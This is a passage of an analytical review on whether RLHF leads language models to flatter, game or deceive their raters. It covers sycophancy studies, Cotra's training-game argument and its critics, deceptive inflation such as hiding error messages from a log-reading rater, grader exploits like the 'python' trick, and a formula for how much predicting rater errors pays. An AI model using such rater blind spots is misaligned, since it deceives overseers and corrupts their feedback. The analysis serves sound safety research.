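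Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between ways of wording or attributing a claim, the base model and the finished model trained from it agreed on which one moved the answer more. But the differences were small in base models. Much of the effect came from mentioning an option at all, and attributing the claim to a professor or the user multiplied the odds by a further factor of about 2.7. That factor was between about 7 and 55 in the finished versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed about the same in the Llama models.

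Backing down when challenged followed a different pattern. After a model answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied that they didn't think that was right, without giving a reason or another answer. Base models mostly kept their answers. The finished models dropped more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and some dropped many of their firmest ones too. This tendency was already present after training on example answers, before any preference training, which then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models.

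Researchers have not settled how often base models abandon correct answers when challenged. Sun and colleagues used the same challenge on questions from the same collection, and found that the base version of Llama 3.1 abandoned 48 percent of its correct answers. Yao and colleagues found that the same model abandoned no more than about 20 percent at any level of confidence. The responses of a model with no training in conversation evidently depend heavily on how researchers set up the conversation. There is stronger evidence that base models have learned whose statements usually carry weight.

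### Does pretraining protect raters or expose them?

Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) sets an optimist, Simplicia, against a pessimist, Doomimir. Doomimir argues that because raters make mistakes, training pushes a model toward playing the training game. Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible, but points out that a network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. She asks why biased ratings should lead to disaster when they might only make the model slightly worse. The conversation is interrupted before Doomimir can answer.

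Davis and another commenter continued the argument in the comments, with Davis writing Simplicia's lines and the commenter writing Doomimir's. The commenter warned that he would not necessarily say everything he wrote for Doomimir himself. Speaking for himself, he answered the point about digits by citing Yudkowsky's claim that raters' errors follow patterns. Where most raters prefer the wrong answer, it is the most common label, and a network will learn it.

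Simplicia argues in the comments that pretraining gives developers a safe starting point. The robot hand that fooled its rater learned everything from scratch by reinforcement learning, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text. RLHF only adjusts the model, with a KL penalty to keep it close to where it started. She expects this to produce some sycophancy, which she considers a real problem. She thinks threatening or bribing raters would be much worse but also much less likely, since the model would have to move far from its starting point.

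Doomimir replies that pretraining makes raters easier to exploit. A model that has read the internet already has the simple idea of offering someone money to call a picture an apple. A model also doesn't need to understand its rater completely before it can exploit the rater's mistakes. It can learn them one at a time, as the robot hand's policy learned that one camera angle worked. So Doomimir agrees with the continuity reply that the ability exists early and grows in pieces, but he denies that this makes anyone safer.

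Another commenter points out that the KL penalty mainly deters outputs that the starting model would almost never produce. Ordinary web text contains plenty of threats, promises and flattery, so staying close to it does not rule them out. A model could therefore become dishonest without behaving strangely enough for the penalty to prevent it.

Simplicia then asks why GPT-4 doesn't threaten its raters, since it can surely think of doing so. Her own explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned reward in the past and need not make a model pursue reward. Doomimir answers that threats don't work, because raters know that the model can neither hurt them nor pay them. He recalls a Boy Scout exercise in which each boy tried to talk a partner into opening his fist. As he remembers it, only two succeeded, one by handing over a real dollar and the other by tricking his partner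 into believing that the exercise had ended. If raters are similar, successful exploitation will look like quiet deception, and the absence of threats is weak evidence of how common it is.

Doomimir's evidence that stronger models exploit raters more was thin. He had heard it from people who had worked with RLHF. When Simplicia asked for details, his author posted a link and said he hadn't looked into it much.

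### Gradual does not mean noticed

Simplicia is most reassured that developers can study today's models and fix the problems they find, and she says this process hasn't failed yet. Doomimir asks how she would know. If raters share a false belief with the developers, the model learns to repeat it and none of them mark it wrong. If nobody has time to check citations, detailed ones win approval whether or not they are real. If an option works well for a year and badly for thirty, as leaded gasoline did, a rater who scores the answer immediately won't see the harm. Each of these faults could grow slowly from one model to the next without producing a warning.

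Undetected errors can even become more common while every measurement improves. Suppose raters catch errors in 10 of every 100 answers from an early model and miss errors in 1. With a later model, they catch 2 and miss 9. Both models are wrong 11 times in 100, but the developer sees the error rate fall from 10 percent to 2 percent. There has been no sudden change, and the developer sees no reason to step in.

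Doomimir recommends experiments in which the final check is better than the labels used in training, because more ratings of the same kind would only repeat the mistake. For example, researchers can train a strong model on labels from a weak one and have people judge the result. He admits that basing his argument on failures that are hard to see may look suspicious. It also limits what he can claim, because a lack of visible trouble fits both his view and Simplicia's.

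OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives some support to each of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had trained too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened other reward signals that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The company had told its testers to focus on tone and style. Some of them felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trial comparisons liked it. Users complained after the release, and OpenAI restored an earlier version within days.

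So the fault was correctable, which is consistent with the continuity reply. But the developer had some warning and gave more weight to approval scores, and the public noticed the flattery because it was absurd. A model that confidently repeated a common misunderstanding of tax law would have pleased the same users in the same trials, and few would have complained afterward.

### Knowing the reader and using the knowledge

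Models start learning about readers almost as soon as they can write, and they learn piece by piece. The continuity reply therefore succeeds against one version of the threshold argument, in which models know nothing useful about their raters until they reach some level of ability, then suddenly do. It doesn't settle whether models begin to use that knowledge against raters just as gradually. Further results from Sun and colleagues show how much that use can depend on something other than ability.

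The researchers strengthened or weakened the features that respond to the presence of an addressee, and measured sycophancy each time. In the conversational versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, sycophancy changed significantly in the expected direction in 58 and 54 of 60 comparisons. In the base versions, it did so in none and 4 of 32. The base models could recognize an addressee about as well, but this recognition had little consistent effect on their sycophancy until further training connected the two.

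Sun and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which every user was named John, and the models were about as sycophantic toward users with other names. The models were responding to the presence of a listener, whoever it was, which is fairly crude. Cotra's Alex does something much more demanding when it works out what a particular rater will miss.

These comparisons follow a model of one size through its training, so they cannot show what happens as models become more capable. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models with up to 72 billion parameters, and an added claim affected the answer at every size, with no sign of a jump. But following a hint in a question takes no skill at deception. In Steinhardt's example, which does involve deception, the best-rewarded answer to a given question can still change abruptly even if the model's chance of fooling the rater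 rises smoothly. To test for this, researchers would have to train models of increasing ability on the same flawed ratings and check their answers against something better than those ratings.

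## The reply that approval training need not produce a model that seeks approval

Other critics of the threshold argument accept that RLHF rewards approval but deny that a model trained this way must come to want approval or look for ways to get it. They point out that a model can know what its raters will approve of without trying to win their approval. Their argument begins with the arithmetic of a single training step.

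### What the training step does

RLHF normally uses a policy-gradient method. Once the reward model has scored the policy's response y to a prompt x, the method changes the network's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behavior. Leaving out the KL penalty,

change in θ = η · (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here η is a small step size and b is a baseline, typically close to the average score. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely. The update makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the baseline, and less likely if its score falls below it.

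Suppose the policy writes four answers, which score 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the baseline is 3. The update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and doesn't directly change the probability of the other two. A flattering answer that would have scored 6 has no effect on the update, because the policy didn't write it.

The reward sets the size and direction of the adjustment. The policy never receives it as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the policy to represent it. Ringer, in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), thinks reinforcement learning is more like asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only those that do than like the common comparison, giving a dog a biscuit for sitting. The breeding eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. A commenter on the piece cautions against thinking only about selection, because training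 changes one network in many small steps, and each step depends on what the network already does.

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, relied on this dependence when he argued in 2022 that reward is not what trained agents aim at. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious motive to press it, since training never strengthened any thoughts about the button. It even has a motive not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about buttons and neglect trash.

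Textbooks contain proofs that certain algorithms find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs assume an agent that tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

His argument covers policy-gradient methods and may not extend to others. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, since these calculate reward when choosing actions.

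### Habits that earn approval

Ringer describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that shows how a policy can earn reward by following something other than the rewarded goal. In the video game CoinRun, the policy earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to the left, the policy still went right. Training had strengthened "go right" as much as "go to the coin," because both had always led to reward.

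Turner uses the same reasoning against the claim that selecting for reward must produce a reward-seeker. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal that is the only red object, training equally favors seeking reward, trying to reach the goal, and approaching red things.

The threshold argument, however, is about cases in which raters make mistakes, so that a policy aiming at approval can outscore an honest one. But a policy that has only learned to sound confident can do so too, wherever raters are swayed by confidence. The table compares three kinds of policy, assuming that each is good at what it does.

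| What the policy does | Rater judges correctly | Rater makes a mistake common in training | Rater makes a mistake new to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | Full reward | Misses the extra reward | Misses the extra reward |
| Does the task, plus tricks that worked before | Full reward | Gets the extra reward | Misses the extra reward |
| Works out what the rater will approve | Full reward | Gets the extra reward | Gets the extra reward |

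If raters keep making the same few mistakes, a set of tricks for exploiting them earns about as much reward as seeking approval in general. Training could then produce a policy that uses those tricks without seeking approval as such. If new kinds of mistakes keep appearing, seeking approval in general earns more reward.

Ringer also distinguishes between these outcomes: raters may approve of bad behavior and so strengthen it directly, or training may produce a policy that has an internal goal closely correlated with approval and deceives people to achieve it. After drawing this distinction, Ringer no longer thought Cotra's training game was certain, but thought it could happen if training first made a model pursue goals.

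Training on varied tasks makes a model more likely to pursue reward in general. Turner acknowledged in his original essay that when training covers a broad range of tasks, every task might strengthen thoughts about reward, while only the task itself strengthens the skills specific to it. He added that broad training also favors simply doing the rewarded activities. Cotra goes further in her appendices on Cold Takes. She thinks developers could conceivably arrange for honesty always to earn the most reward if the set of tasks is narrow. But she thinks that when the tasks are many, varied and tricky, a model does better by asking how to maximize reward in each one, and that its advantage grows with the number of unfamiliar situations.

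Developers of general-purpose models want varied tasks, so this point favors Cotra. But the raters' mistakes may vary much less than the tasks. Raters who fall for a confident tone in medical answers probably fall for it in legal ones, so a model could exploit both mistakes with the single habit of sounding confident.

### Do models have goals at all?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic than Turner's argument alone would justify. In *AI is easy to control*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, which Steven Byrnes considers much too low in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Their *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) addresses scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power.

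They reject the assumption that a model contains a separate goal that the rest of the model serves. In their view, a model learns many rules for different contexts, and people say it has a goal when that is a convenient summary of its behavior. Even an explicit objective inside a system may explain little about what the system does. They imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given more plans to choose from, the program would find ones that exploit quirks in the estimate, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

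That may be reassuring about scheming, but much less so about gaming. Critics of approval training fear a plan that scores perfectly and treats no patients, and the hospital program produces one without any motive to deceive.

Belrose and Pope mainly target the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that many goals would lead a model to fake good behavior in training, while only a few would make it behave well sincerely, so training is more likely to produce a faker. They answer with a parallel case in which researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Among the functions that fit those 992 answers, far more get nearly every other problem wrong than add correctly, yet the network also solved problems outside the training set.

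In another experiment they cite, researchers deliberately made networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These were close to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5 percent of new cases right. So training can be much more likely to produce one network than others that fit the training data equally well, and the network it produces is often the kind developers want.

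This reply is a good answer to any argument that assumes honest and dishonest models score equally well in training, but Cotra thinks dishonest models score higher. In the addition example, the answers were correct. If whoever wrote them had always forgotten to carry the one, a network good at finding patterns would probably have learned to make the same mistake.

Cotra anticipated the argument that models generalize surprisingly well. She replies in her appendices that training is surprisingly good at producing models that earn high reward and, in new situations, keep doing what would have earned it. Such generalization is no comfort if what earns reward is sometimes wrong. When a reader suggested to Belrose that training might reward scheming over honesty, she answered that she felt no need to address this without a concrete proposal for how it would happen. That answer is reasonable for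 plots to gain power but not for gaming the raters, because training rewards confident mistakes whenever raters prefer them.

Belrose and Pope hold that reinforcement learning, like other training, shapes a model to reproduce a pattern of behavior. On this view, if the rewarded behavior included flattery and impressive but irrelevant citations, the model should produce more of both, and perhaps of similar tricks, without looking for new ways to mislead. That would be selective gaming limited to familiar mistakes, the second row of the table. They acknowledge that nobody knows which learned patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations. Cotra says she could change her mind if she saw a stronger argument that models carry over habits from training rather than goals.

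They also argue that networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behavior drastically in response to a subtle cue. The same bias would work against a model that deceives only when small signs suggest nobody will check. They give this argument only a few lines, though, and Yao and colleagues found that adding a short claim to a question shifted the answers of the models they tested.

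### What a model learns first

A model might also stay honest because it learned honesty before it could get away with deceit, much as children can learn not to steal while adults can still catch them. By the time it could deceive its evaluators undetected, it might answer honestly out of habit nearly every time, leaving few deceptive answers for training to strengthen.

Turner's 2022 essay relied on a stronger version of this claim. He thought reward would have to take hold early in training to become an agent's main aim, but at that stage the agent doesn't know what reward is. People likewise come to care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

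By 2025 Turner had given up this argument because, as Cotra had pointed out in 2022, language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he used to, partly for this reason and partly because models read so many descriptions of clever AI systems chasing reward that they may imitate them.

The remaining argument is that a model may know all about reward and still be bad at deceiving people. In Steinhardt's example, deception earns more reward than honesty only if the model rarely gets caught, so training at first favors honesty over any deception that takes practice. Honesty has no such early advantage over flattery, which takes little skill and which base models already show to some degree.

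Cotra doubts that honest habits would survive if training kept rewarding deception. She notes that people find lying difficult, but that many do it when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents do when their lives depend on it. In the discussion of her essay, she compares working out what earns the most reward to writing a sonnet. A capable model has this ability, and training will push the model to use it because doing so raises the reward. Her claim is about which behavior training selects, whatever the model's motive.

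Her critic in that discussion asked why neuroscientists don't put electrodes in their own brains, since they know that stimulating the right area is intensely rewarding. But neuroscientists who avoid the electrodes never receive the stimulation, so it can't change what they want, whereas a language model chooses its words partly at random and may write something flattering by chance. If that answer scores above the baseline, the update makes flattery more likely, whatever the model's values were. Good values protect the model only if they prevent such answers or make them very rare.

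Another commenter described an outcome between the two positions, in which a model might learn roughly what people want, get steadily better at providing it, and pick up some extra ways of earning reward where the feedback is poor. The commenter expected helping people to make up a large part of what the model ended up caring about, because it earns reward far more consistently than any trick does. Cotra agreed that a model's early motives are probably a collection of rules of thumb, but she expects training to reshape them toward the training game as the model grows more capable.

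### Evidence that would decide between them

The reply holds if raters seldom reward gaming during training, or if honest habits formed early persist despite the rewards for gaming. Cotra suggested testing the second possibility by training a model to pursue red things, by whatever means worked, and then rewarding it for a while for pursuing blue ones. If it still pursued red, she would find it more plausible that a model could stay honest when training rewarded dishonesty. CoinRun doesn't test this, because going right never lowered the policy's reward during training. A positive result would also be weak evidence if the model had hardly ever tried pursuing blue, since the new rewards would have had almost no such behavior to reinforce.

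Turner predicts that nobody will show ordinary reinforcement learning producing what he calls a reward optimizer, a system that reliably chooses getting reward over completing the task when it can do only one. By his criteria, a counterexample would have to choose reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, without being instructed to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward itself, for instance by changing a stored score or deceiving whoever assigns it.

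Turner separates this from specification gaming, which means finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that merely stores the answers to its tests. He regards nearly all the misbehavior seen so far as specification gaming and says his argument was never meant to rule it out. The reply is therefore much narrower than its slogan suggests, because a model could exploit every flaw in its unit tests without contradicting Turner's claim.

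For code, exploiting a weak test is fairly clearly different from rewriting the record of the score. The distinction nearly disappears with human raters, because a misleading answer is an unintended way to score well that also deceives the person who assigns the score. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer doesn't require the system to represent reward. If a model reliably preferred approval to accuracy when the two conflicted, he and Cotra could describe its behavior in almost the same terms. They would still disagree about whether training is likely to produce such a model or only one with a few bad habits that score well.

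Reading a model's written reasoning also cannot settle whether it seeks approval. Turner points out that a model that writes that it will do something "to get higher reward" may be using a loose phrase for doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Some writers now treat reward-seeking as a real possibility and ask how dangerous it would be. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers it, along with a broader desire for one's behavior to score well or be reinforced, the most notable candidate for an unintended motive, and reports various signs of such motives in existing models. It also argues that these motives may take little to satisfy. If a model wants a high score from a grader, developers can simply give it one without changing the model. That would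 not satisfy Alex, the model in Cotra's story, if it wanted high rewards indefinitely, because it would then have a reason to make sure nobody could ever stop the rewards.

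## How much a model gains by predicting rater errors

Cotra's argument holds only if honesty scores much lower than exploiting rater errors, and both replies to it are more convincing if the gap is small. The gap depends on how often raters make mistakes that a model could foresee, and on how well the model foresees them.

Suppose raters approve or reject each answer, and let e be the share of inputs on which they predictably approve a wrong answer and reject the right one. A model that always answers correctly gets approval on 1 − e of its inputs. A model that also predicts its raters perfectly can give the wrong answer on the rest and get approval on every input, so predicting rater errors adds at most e. If e is 5 percent, it raises the approval rate from 95 to 100 percent.

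### Random and systematic errors

Random errors add nothing to e. If a rater presses the wrong button 20 percent of the time, whatever the answer says, a right answer wins approval 80 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent, on every input. Knowing the rater well doesn't help the model, because nothing indicates which presses will be wrong. Adding random errors at a rate n also reduces the most that gaming can add from e to e(1 − 2n), which is 3 points instead of 5 in this example.

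This distinction limits what Simplicia's handwritten-digit example can show. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a few correct labels and many random ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognized more than 90 percent of digits. The random labels pull the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels add up because a digit's correct label is still slightly more common than any one wrong label.

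Rolnick and colleagues also tried lopsided errors, in which one wrong label was more common than the others. Accuracy held up until that label became about as common as the right one. But the errors depended only on which digit a picture showed, so no recognizable group of pictures had the wrong label most of the time. Raters who consistently prefer confident wrong answers create such a group, so the result doesn't apply to them.

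In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) give a proof with a similar limit for errors that are equally likely to produce any of the wrong labels. With enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. The limit is 90 percent for ten digits, but only 50 percent when a rater chooses between two answers.

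Reinforcement learning also responds very differently to the two kinds of error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, and built mistakes into the grader. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. In another run, the grader approved any answer containing the word "python," and the model learned to write something resembling a Python program, followed by an arbitrary number. Its final accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct grader, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors.

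The "python" grader also shows that e can understate what a model gains by gaming, because e measures the gain for a model that can already do the work. The grader approved right answers too, so a model that always added correctly would have earned full reward, and e was zero. But the model in training did not always add correctly, and the trick was easier than the arithmetic. If a model gets a share a of its tasks right, it gains 1 − a from a trick that always wins approval, which can be far more than e on hard tasks. A less able model may therefore game tasks it can't do, even when e is zero.

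Wrong answer keys do milder damage, because the mistakes differ from question to question and the model can't learn a general trick from them. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results after 60 percent of the answers were randomly changed, though changing 90 percent was worse than training on one correct example. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's own most frequent wrong answers instead. In most settings, accuracy stayed close to normal when these made up as much as 30 percent of the key. Zhu and Kang (2026) are more pessimistic in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They found that about 16 percent of the answers labeled wrong in an earlier experiment were right. After they removed these, training only on wrong answers left the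 model about 9 points less accurate than training on correct ones. Even so, accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong answers rose.

### What imperfect predictions are worth

A real model would spot only some of its raters' errors, and would sometimes expect an error where there was none. Let r be the share of errors it spots and q the share of its guesses that are right. It then makes re/q guesses per input on average. The right guesses, re of them, each win an approval that honesty would have lost. The wrong guesses, re(1 − q)/q of them, each lose an approval that honesty would have won, because the model has given a wrong answer to a rater who would have approved the right one. The net gain is

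re − re(1 − q)/q = re(2q − 1)/q

The table gives this gain in percentage points of approval for four levels of skill at predicting raters.

| Share of errors spotted (r) | Share of guesses that are right (q) | Gain if e = 1% | Gain if e = 5% | Gain if e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

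Gaming increases reward only if more than half of the guesses are right, and a penalty for getting caught raises that threshold, as in Steinhardt's example. If e is 5 percent, a model with little insight into its raters gains almost nothing from gaming. A model that fails 30 percent of its tasks can usually gain much more by learning to do them, unless it finds a trick as general as "python." Once it fails only 1 percent, the raters' errors are the larger source of extra reward. So as a model improves, the possible gain from gaming grows relative to the gain from learning the tasks, even if its raters stay the same.

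Even when the average gain is small, training can push the model strongly toward wrong answers on particular inputs. Many current methods compare several answers to the same prompt. Where the rater errs, the wrong answer scores a full point higher than the right one, however rare such prompts are. A small e therefore limits how much gaming adds to the total, but training can still reinforce the wrong answer wherever the error occurs. The formula doesn't cover how far this effect spreads to other inputs, which depends on how the model generalizes.

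### Raters who see only part of the work

Even careful, unbiased raters make systematic errors if they can't see everything the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a theorem about this case. Their rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the work by how good it probably was. Standard RLHF treats these judgments as if the rater had seen everything, so it favors the policy whose work looks best. How good the work looks and how good it is differ only by the rater's misjudgments:

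apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Each term is an average over everything the policy does. If no policy both looks best and is best, the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the one that is best. For the equation to hold, the rater must overestimate the best-looking policy's work more, underestimate it less, or both.

A policy can look better by increasing how much the rater overestimates it, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. It can also reduce how much the rater underestimates it, at the expense of the real work, which they call overjustification. They prove that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must do at least one of these, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, one of the researchers compares the policy to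 a child whose parents want the house clean. Deceptive inflation is like sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustification is like repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it while they watch television.

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The assistant can add a short command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one that shows an error, so the assistant gets the most reward by hiding its errors. In simulations, the assistant stopped hiding errors at the mathematically predicted level of rater suspicion.

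More suspicion can create the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message. If the rater takes silence to mean the assistant did nothing, the assistant gets more reward by printing a long log that the rater would rather not read. This wastes the rater's time, but a count of wrong answers would not include it because the answer isn't wrong. Filan sees some good in this, since someone worried about what an AI is doing may be glad of the extra information.

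The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is, and it doesn't require the policy to understand its rater. Emmons says that he and his colleagues deliberately chose a definition of deception that a policy can meet by trial and error. The theorem adds to the threshold argument by giving a reason to expect exploitable errors even from raters without prejudices, whenever they can't see part of the work.

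One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater could see and what the rater would assume about the rest. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, this produced the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. But it requires knowing the rater's beliefs, and even then the ratings sometimes don't contain enough information. For example, if the log of a successful installation looks the same with and without the command that hides errors, ratings of the log can't show whether the rater minds the command.

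### How often evaluators are wrong

Most published error rates measure something related to e, not e itself, and many of the recent ones are for graders. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers. The difference matters because a model can gain little from wrongful rejections beyond learning which format the checker accepts.

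Some model judges are easy to fool. Llama-3-70B approved single symbols and stock openings that contained no answer 80.6 percent of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 approved them 6 percent of the time. For code, a program that repeatedly searched for bad solutions found one that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. This figure measures the opportunity for gaming better than an ordinary error rate does, because it counts tasks on which some wrong answer would pass, not just the wrong answers that a model happened to produce. But correct repairs usually pass too, so gaming the tests mostly benefits models that can't produce correct repairs.

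Human experts find faults that graders miss. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with doctorates read 300 solutions that leading models gave to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, and found that 35 percent relied on shortcuts. The researchers chose many of the solutions because they looked suspicious, so the overall rate is probably different.

Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, including some scores that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and to 10 percent of the correct scores. They caught 55 percent of the largest errors but only 29 percent of the smallest. Checking a judge's scores is different from rating answers directly, but these figures suggest that expertise alone doesn't make e small.

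Human-written answer keys can be very unreliable. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found mistakes in 62 percent. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20 percent of labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on individual steps in mathematical solutions. Neither figure separates systematic errors from random ones.

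Ordinary ratings also vary a great deal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a collection of ratings by people in many countries. The typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model preferred the answer people had rejected in 26 percent of comparisons in a widely used dataset. A separate language model often agreed with the reward model in these cases. The people may have been wrong, or the two models may have made the same mistake. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to ambiguous examples.

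### Why disagreement is a poor guide to e

Disagreement between raters is easier to measure than e, but it is a poor guide to e. On questions with two possible answers, one of them right, raters who each made independent random mistakes 16.4 percent of the time would agree 72.6 percent of the time. That is the agreement rate of Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, yet e would be zero. If raters all believed the same myth about a medicine, they would agree every time, and e could be large.

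Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording and differences in values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes mental-health experts who judged AI answers differently because they followed different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging their scores can't resolve the disagreement. Coyne adds that agreement is a sensible check on raters only when they are all trying to match the same standard.

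But a model might gain even from disagreements in which no rater is wrong. If it could tell which clinical philosophy a rater followed, it could tailor its answers to that philosophy and win more approval. So e can understate how much a model could gain from knowing its raters, while the disagreement rate can greatly overstate it.

### Whether assisted raters can keep up

AI assistance is the obvious way to improve raters at scale, and the table of gains shows how much they would need to improve. From the first row to the third, the model gets better at predicting raters, which increases its gain about tenfold. To hold the gain at 0.375 points as the model improves, the developer would have to cut e from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

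*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, of which people confirmed 263. It also found 60 percent of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted into papers. If an assistant caught the same share of raters' errors and the raters always followed its advice, e would fall from 5 percent to 2 percent. The gain for the model in the third row would then fall from 3.8 points to about 1.5, which is still four times what the less skilled model gained from unassisted raters.

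Three such assistants with independent errors would cut e to about 0.3 percent, which would be enough. But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The policy may also share those mistakes if developers built it from similar data, which could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

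Raters must also act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel*, people often recognized when the AI's score contained a planted error, but this had little effect on the ratings they submitted. They revised their ratings in 21 percent of cases with a planted error and in 17 percent of cases where the AI's score was correct.

Evidence from graders suggests that an evaluator who doesn't improve will miss a larger share of mistakes as models get stronger. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI checker, working without an answer key, caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. The test involved no reinforcement learning, so the stronger model had not learned to fool this checker, and its mistakes were just harder to see. If people have the same difficulty, e will rise unless raters improve along with the models.

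Repairing an evaluator can work, at least against known tricks. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained a model judge on strings that had fooled it. Its mistaken approvals during reinforcement learning fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that these approvals had caused. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges between about 9 and 31 percent of the time. Policies in training may never find those strings, but a model that can predict the judges' errors could still exploit them.

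To find out which side is gaining, researchers would need to measure e, r and q together over several generations of models. They could use tasks whose answers they can establish through slow, expensive checks, and have several raters judge each answer under normal time limits. The errors most raters share would give an estimate of e. Some of the answers would have to be ones a model chose to please the raters, since its ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch. To measure r and q, the researchers would also ask each model which wrong answers raters would accept. Raters would judge the answers once alone and once with an assistant as capable as the model they were judging.

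If re(2q − 1)/q fell from one generation of models to the next when raters had assistance, rating would be improving faster than the models' ability to predict it. The test needs tasks whose right answers someone can establish, so it would be least informative about work that nobody can check, which is Cotra's concern and matters most to the threshold argument.

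## Whether training can discover what raters miss

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the policy tries, so raters may have serious blind spots that a model never finds. This limit protects well against models that find exploits by chance, but much less against models that can find them by reasoning.

### How often a model must try an exploit

If the policy tries an exploit with probability p on each attempt at a task, and training includes N attempts, the expected number of tries is Np. The chance of at least one try is

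1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

In a million attempts, the policy will try a one-in-100,000 exploit about ten times, but it has only about a 1 percent chance of trying a one-in-100-million exploit even once. A million attempts is a lot for a published experiment; the 325 training runs in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) averaged about 60,000 each.

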